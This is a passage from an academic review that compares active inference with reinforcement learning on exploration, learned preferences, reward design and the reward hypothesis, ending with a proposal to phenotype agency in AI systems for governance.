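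Wei's main theorem concerns how far the epistemic value bonus makes up for open-loop planning. It covers two open-loop planners, one that counts only reward and one that adds epistemic value, both of which update their beliefs as real observations arrive. For each, Wei derives an upper limit on the reward it can lose relative to the Bayes-optimal RL policy. The limit is lower for the planner with epistemic value, but the improvement grows in proportion to the planning horizon, while the part of the limit due to missing information grows with the square of the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, a horizon of roughly ten steps, and rewards no larger than 1, the bonus reduces that part from 90 units to 80.

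The theorem also needs strong assumptions. Preferences must be strong enough that an observation adds more reward than it uses up in epistemic value. The planner with epistemic value must be at least as close to the Bayes-optimal policy as the other planner, on a measure that Wei defines. Every step must provide at least 2 nats of information, enough to single out one of about seven equally likely possibilities. Neither example meets this last condition, because the cue provides 0.69 nats and the lake provides none once the agent knows the context. Even where the assumptions hold, a smaller upper bound on a planner's loss does not prove that its loss is smaller.

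An experiment in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) shows how incomplete the compensation can be. It tested several planners in a small maze with a hidden goal. A cue reveals the goal, but leaving the cue puts the agent on a random square, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. The agent can also settle for a safe reward of 0.33 instead of trying for a reward of 1. Over 200 episodes, standard open-loop active inference visited the cue 66% of the time and reached the goal 61% of the time. Sophisticated inference, which plans over the beliefs it would hold later, always visited the cue and reached the goal 94% of the time. A new planner, which lets future actions depend on future states, visited the cue and reached the goal in every episode.

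Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, use the same maze to separate curiosity from closed-loop planning, and conclude that neither is enough alone. This holds for the planners they tested, but not for the Bayes-optimal RL policy. Reading the cue leads to a reward of 1 and the safe option to 0.33, so a planner that predicts what it will believe after the cue should read it to get the higher reward, even without an information bonus.

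### Does curiosity follow from minimizing free energy?

If RL can explore without a bonus, active inference might still have the better explanation of why an agent explores when no reward is at stake. Sajid and colleagues present curiosity as a consequence of minimizing free energy, with no heuristics involved. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They argue that the natural way to extend variational free energy to future observations gives a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future:

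free energy of the future = E[log Q(s | o) − log P(o, s | C)]

expected free energy = E[log Q(s | π) − log P(o, s | C)]

The only difference is in the first term. The free energy of the future uses the agent's belief after the observation, as variational free energy does, while expected free energy uses the belief before it. The gap between the two is the information gain:

expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

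Variational free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from where they started. Millidge and colleagues show that the free energy of the future keeps this penalty, so an agent that minimizes it tries to satisfy its preferences while learning as little as possible. They conclude that expected free energy has an epistemic term because it is defined that way.

How much the agent avoids learning depends on how its preferences enter the model. In Sajid and colleagues' version, adding the information gain back to expected free energy leaves only the negative of the pragmatic value, so the agent would be indifferent to information. Extending free energy into the future does not make the agent curious in either version.

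Millidge and colleagues also compare the free energy of the future and expected free energy as bounds on expected surprise, which is measured against the agent's preferences. The free energy of the future is an upper bound, as variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Expected free energy normally lies below expected surprise, so an agent can lower it by learning something even if its observations match its preferences no better than before.

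Sajid and colleagues defend their ambiguity term in a footnote, but this does not answer the argument. The formula they reject there is the free energy of the expected future, a second proposal by Millidge and colleagues that omits the term, rather than the free energy of the future. Sajid and colleagues say that agents that minimize this second formula are less averse to ambiguity and do not seek information.

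The first half of that is right, but the second half goes too far. Millidge and colleagues' second proposal keeps the full information gain and adds a reward for unpredictable observations. If one observation reveals the context and another is a meaningless coin toss, each with 0.69 nats of entropy, an agent that minimizes expected free energy is drawn only to the first, whereas an agent that follows the second proposal is drawn equally to both. That is a good reason to keep the ambiguity term in a noisy world. But the frozen lake has almost no ambiguity, so both agents would be about equally keen to visit square 6.

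More recent work tries to ground expected free energy in variational inference again. Nuijten and colleagues prove that an agent can plan with expected free energy by minimizing ordinary variational free energy, if its model includes "epistemic priors". These raise the probability of actions that lead to varied states, of states that give clear observations, and of observations from which the agent can learn about its model. The agent then minimizes the expected free energy of its plans plus a penalty for changing its beliefs. This puts planning and perception under one objective, but Nuijten and colleagues choose the priors to produce that objective, so the question of why an agent should be curious becomes the question of why it should have these priors.

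*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, makes the choice explicit by rewriting the epistemic priors as entropy terms added to variational free energy. Without these terms, minimizing variational free energy is ordinary inference and gives the agent no drive to explore. Planning needs a separate correction, which stops the agent from assuming that chance events will turn out in its favor.

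The full method ran for 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds. On a version of Frozen Lake with noisy sensors and a scan action, it succeeded 95.9% of the time, against 54.5% for a planner with the planning correction but no epistemic terms. In Wumpus World, where the agent has to locate hazards from local clues, the figures were 40.7% and 5.5%. In RockSample, an agent can spend time checking whether rocks are valuable before it collects them. The full method earned an average reward of 4.01, while every other planner tested went straight to the exit for a reward of 1.00.

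These results show that the epistemic terms matter a great deal to this family of planners, but not that an agent needs curiosity to check rocks. The other planners were versions with terms removed and an earlier active inference method, and none was a Bayes-optimal RL policy. By definition, such a policy earns at least as much expected reward as any other, so in RockSample it would average at least 4.01 and have to check rocks too.

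Another derivation, in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), produces an objective with no explicit curiosity term. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues rebuild the theory from Bayesian and causal inference. Their objective rewards the agent for predicting what happens next, for reaching preferred states and for keeping its actions varied. They compare the last two parts to maximum-entropy RL. They also say that researchers applying active inference to adaptive control have largely rediscovered known exploration methods, such as information gain, without major practical improvements over the best RL.

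## Preferences, learned goals and what counts as an agent

Most of the agents described so far had preferences that a designer either specified or set to zero. Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their own preferences, because they think what counts as rewarding depends on the agent, not its environment.

### Where reward comes from

Sajid and colleagues treat a reward as an observation, like a position on the grid. An observation is rewarding only because the agent prefers it, so it might not be rewarding to another agent, or to the same agent later.

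Sajid and colleagues also argue that RL's explanation of behaviour is circular, because rewards reinforce the behaviour that secures rewards. For example, someone goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, but we infer that coffee is rewarding from their going there.

This complaint is fair when an observer infers a reward from behaviour and then uses it to explain the same behaviour. It does not apply to the frozen lake, where the designers set the value of the Frisbee at 100 points before any agent moved. An agent can fail to earn that reward, as the Q-learning agent with decaying random moves did in about a fifth of its episodes. Replacing the word "reward" with "preference" doesn't remove the circularity, because explaining behaviour by preferences inferred from it is just as circular.

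RL can also accommodate rewards that belong to the agent. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, from objective goals, where a designer supplies it. Their theorem about the reward hypothesis applies to both. Subjective goals seem to describe animals better. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that biological agents typically have no ground-truth reward function, because what counts as reward depends on the goal they are pursuing. In practice, the frameworks differ in whether the agent may change its reward. Sutton and Barto say it must not be able to, whereas an active inference agent may learn new preferences from experience.

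### Learning to prefer the hole

The agent learns its preferences by counting outcomes. It keeps a separate count for each possible score (positive, negative or neutral) at each time step of an episode. All the counts start at 1, so the agent begins with no preference. Each outcome it observes adds to the matching count, and that count's share of the total for the time step becomes the preferred probability of the outcome. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which represents uncertainty about a set of probabilities. If each observation adds 1, an agent that was in the hole at the fourth time step of five episodes has a count of 6 for the hole's score and 1 for each of the others. Its preferred probability of being in the hole at that time step is therefore 75%.

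Sajid and colleagues ran this simulation 10 times for each of two outcomes. In one set of runs, the agents found the hole first, kept falling into it and learned to prefer it. In the other, they kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that.

One accidental fall can give the agent a lasting preference for the hole. After the fall, the count for the hole is 2 and the count for the Frisbee is still 1, so the log-preference for the hole is higher by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In these runs the agent stays in the hole until the episode ends, so a plan that includes three time steps there gains this advantage three times. If only pragmatic value is considered and the temperature is 1, the agent is now 8 times as likely to choose the hole as the Frisbee, and 27 times as likely after a second fall.

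In another 10 runs, the agent had to learn what it would observe on each square as well as what it preferred. Every square was worth visiting at first because the agent could learn something there. But its preferences soon became strong enough to end the exploration, and after five trials it went straight to the hole. A later passage in the paper contradicts this, saying that the agent learned to prefer ice for the first three time steps and then the goal. The hole and the Frisbee are both three moves from the start, so every agent spends its first three time steps on ice, whatever its preferences, and the counts recorded this as a preference for ice.

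Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agents as successful. In their view, an agent succeeds if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and maintains it over time by minimizing free energy, even if it earns no reward. They concede that such "ulterior motives" are clearly undesirable when a designer wants the agent to solve a specific problem.

The criterion is also easy to meet. Without rewards, the Q-learning agent walked in the same circle until time ran out, which is consistent behaviour. Only the requirement to minimize free energy excludes it. Sajid and colleagues add that outcomes an agent can achieve support its viability in its environment, but falling through the ice is also an achievable outcome, and it does not support viability.

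In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a 16-by-16 frozen lake and a three-dimensional room that the agent saw as small images. The agent first learned a model of its world from random movement, then learned preferences by counting, without any reward. On a lake that never changed, it settled into a small area. When the map kept changing, its preferences remained uncertain and it went on exploring. The researchers warn that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. They also say the method would be straightforward to add to Bayesian RL agents, so learning preferences this way does not require active inference.

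### What an agent observes and what it wants

An agent that learns its preferences by counting outcomes uses a record of what has happened to define what it wants. This step is easy to miss in the 2021 paper because it uses P(o) for both predictions and preferences. Champion, Bowman and colleagues insist in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that these are different distributions. They call the agent's predictions the forecast and its preferences the target, and they point out that the target is not part of the agent's model of the world.

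The gap between what an agent expects and what it prefers gives it a reason to act. Suppose someone in a cold room expects it to stay at 12 degrees but would prefer 20. They can close the gap by turning on the heating. An agent that learns its preferences by counting what it observes can also close the gap without warming the room, by staying there until it prefers 12 degrees. Both methods reduce the risk term in expected free energy.

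The idea that an agent comes to want what it usually observes can reasonably be defended for animals. The temperatures an animal has felt all its life are ones it can survive, and natural selection has removed lineages that sought out lethal ones, so what the animal usually observes is good evidence of what it needs. Five episodes on a simulated lake involve no such selection. Even in people the inference can fail, since someone with chronic pain feels it every day without coming to want it.

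Champion and colleagues identify another difficulty, which arises when observations are noisy. To derive both splits of expected free energy from one definition, they have to assume that states produce observations in the same way in the target as in the agent's model. This limits the preferences a designer can choose. Suppose a light shows green or red and matches the true state 90% of the time. Even an agent that is always in the green state will see green only 90% of the time, so no distribution over states fits a preference for seeing green 99% of the time.

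### Do preferences avoid the problem of bad rewards?

Sajid and colleagues say that active inference bypasses the difficulty of writing a good reward function because it uses prior preferences instead. Filippo Torresan, Ryota Kanai and Manuel Baltieri disagree in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, arguing that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function" and that the designer usually has to do it in advance.

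An experiment by Torresan and colleagues shows how much the choice of preferences matters. Agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Some had "hard" goals, with almost all the preference on one square, while others had "soft" goals, with preference spread according to distance. Half of the agents also received goal shaping, a separate target for each time step. The researchers trained 10 agents of each of the four types for 200 episodes.

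All the agents with hard goals and shaping reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onward. Agents without shaping learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. But they eventually found all six shortest routes, whereas the shaped agents kept to one route and learned less about the grid. RL designers face the same trade-off when they decide whether to reward intermediate steps.

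The agents without shaping also had a problem that is easy to overlook when writing preferences. Torresan and colleagues found that these agents sometimes gave a lower risk to unfamiliar plans that failed than to plans that reached the goal. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the preference be 92% for the goal square and 1% for each of the other eight:

| Belief about the agent's position | Risk |
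|---|---|
| Certainly on the goal square | 0.08 nats |
| Certainly on another square | 4.61 nats |
| Equally likely to be on any square | 1.91 nats |

A familiar four-move route to the goal spends three time steps on other squares, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or about 13.9 nats. A plan whose effects are completely unknown has a total risk of 4 × 1.91, or about 7.6 nats. The agent therefore has a reason to try the unknown plan. Doing so helps it learn, but isn't what the designer asked for.

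Designers can also obtain preferences without writing them by hand. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists three ways to do this: reusing an RL environment's rewards, learning from experience and learning from expert demonstrations. Reusing rewards carries over any mistakes in them. Demonstrations let a person guide what the agent learns to prefer, while learning from experience alone can produce an agent that seeks out holes. The problem of specifying a goal remains in all three cases, although a probability distribution may sometimes be a more convenient way to write it down.

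### Which goals can a reward express?

The reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximizing expected total reward, is also open to dispute. Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer can combine these into one reward by giving each a weight. But if the goal is to be as fast as possible while keeping average energy use below a limit, an option that exceeds the limit on its own may fall below it when mixed with a more economical one. Mixing two options with the same third option can therefore change which of the two is better, which the independence axiom rules out.

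Abel and colleagues add that the independence axiom rules out some attitudes to risk. They recommend keeping rewards but being open to other ways of describing goals, including constraints and logical conditions. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, draw on the open-ended search for novelty and theories of how life began.

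Bowling and colleagues defend the hypothesis against the common objection that people often behave irrationally. The hypothesis concerns goals, and someone can pursue a coherent goal badly. They also show that their fifth axiom, about time, is unnecessary if the reward may depend on the agent's entire history.

Active inference can express a goal that breaks the independence axiom. The agent that wanted 80% tea and 20% coffee prefers a machine that always gives tea to one that always gives coffee. By independence, it should also prefer the tea machine to one that sometimes gives coffee instead, but it prefers the mixed machine. No fixed reward for each drink can reproduce this ranking, although few designers of such an agent would need to express it.

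### Active inference as a model of agency

Abel and colleagues complain that RL has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. Q-learning, for example, is one procedure an agent could follow, not a general account of what an agent is. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers active inference as such an account.

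They begin with a physical description of an agent and its environment changing together over time, which separates the external world, the agent's observations and the actions it controls. Their main assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of events in the external world determines what the agent observes and does. They say this holds for anything that obeys classical mechanics, including people, and distinguishes people from small particles.

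They then define the agent's predictions as the probabilities of what will happen given its past and a course of action. They define its preferences as the probabilities of what will happen given its past alone. For any course of action, −log P(actions | past) equals expected free energy plus two further terms, which measure how far the external world leaves the agent's observations and actions undetermined. The terms vanish for a precise agent, which leaves

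−log P(actions | past) = G(actions)

So the actions with the lowest expected free energy are the ones the agent is most likely to take.

The proof assumes that the external world determines what the agent observes. This leaves no ambiguity, so the ambiguity term is zero for every agent the proof covers. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues present minimizing ambiguity as a basic feature of agency, but their proof shows only that these agents minimize risk.

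The paper's definition of preferences also infers what an agent wants from what it observes. Suppose someone leaves home late nine days out of ten, and misses the bus on those days but catches it on the others. Before we know when they leave, the probability that they miss the bus is 0.9, so the definition gives missing it a probability of 0.9 in their preferences. Leaving late then has an expected free energy of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and leaving on time has an expected free energy of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. Converting these scores back into probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.1, the frequencies we started with.

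Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues claim that any RL agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. The bus example shows why this claim is plausible but weak. The same model would fit someone who caught the bus every day, and a description that can fit any behaviour cannot predict what the person will do tomorrow unless we add something else.

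Reward has the same weakness. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that any fixed rule from states to actions maximizes reward if the agent gets +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by defining a goal as a preference over possible histories before considering the environment or the agent's behaviour. Their axioms could not exclude anything if the goal were defined afterwards.

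Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues reply that rewriting an algorithm as active inference exposes its assumptions, because every difference in behaviour becomes a difference in the agent's world model. A common notation can help with this even if it makes no predictions. But behaviour alone often fits more than one set of assumptions. An agent that avoids square 6 may want the Frisbee and believe that square 6 is the hole, or it may believe that the Frisbee is there and dislike Frisbees. To tell which, we need other evidence about its beliefs or preferences, such as its code.

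The same paper also argues for active inference as a way to build agents. In a two-step maze, one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue elsewhere reveals which is which. The active inference agent reads the cue and then collects $1,000. The reward-maximizing agents treat the cue and the two arms as equally good first moves. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the rewards, such as −1 for waiting in the middle and −1,001 for the losing arm, would make the reward maximizers behave like the active inference agent. They object that such tuning is arbitrary and becomes impractical in complex environments. A reward maximizer that plans both steps needs only the change to the losing arm, because reading the cue first is then worth $1,000, while trying an arm first is worth $999.50 on average.

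Active inference can be treated as a design for agents or as a theory of what agents are, and each needs different evidence. The design has to perform well against other designs, as in the maze or on the frozen lake, while the theory has to rule out some systems as agents or some behaviour by agents. The active inference agent's high score on the lake is no evidence that animals minimize expected free energy. A proof that every precise agent minimizes it would not help an engineer choose preferences for a robot.

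### Measuring agency in AI systems

In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) want to use these models to measure how much agency an AI system has. They borrow the idea of phenotyping from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's symptoms and look for the parameters that explain them.

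Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston define agency by three criteria. An agent's actions must be based on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be explainable by its internal states. Beliefs about hidden states and preferences over observations play separate roles in their model, so an agent can believe it is in one situation and want another. But they also say that an active inference agent is guaranteed to be rational given its model, and they attribute any odd behaviour to mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences, so an agent described this way cannot fail the rationality criterion.

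Sajid and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. They calculate it in a small maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it cannot leave that side and keeps seeing the same thing.

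| Situation | Actions with distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| In a trap | 1 | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

At the start, left and right count as one action because each is equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock. The cue makes them distinguishable, so gaining information increases the agent's control.

The result depends on how the designer represents the maze. In the version supplied with pymdp, a software library for active inference, the agent also observes its position, so every action has a different result and empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues note this and suggest measuring empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about. They also note that if the measure accounts for the agent's preferences, an agent that always wants cheese has no empowerment,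 because it always makes the same choice.

They conclude that people who govern AI systems should match their controls to each system's level of agency. Physical constraints would suit systems with no agency, direct controls and changes to preferences would suit those with intermediate agency, and highly agentic systems would need social or normative input that engages their own model of the world. The maze does not test any of these controls. Its three levels of agency also come from one agent in three situations, so they do not yet show that empowerment can distinguish more agentic AI systems from less agentic ones.
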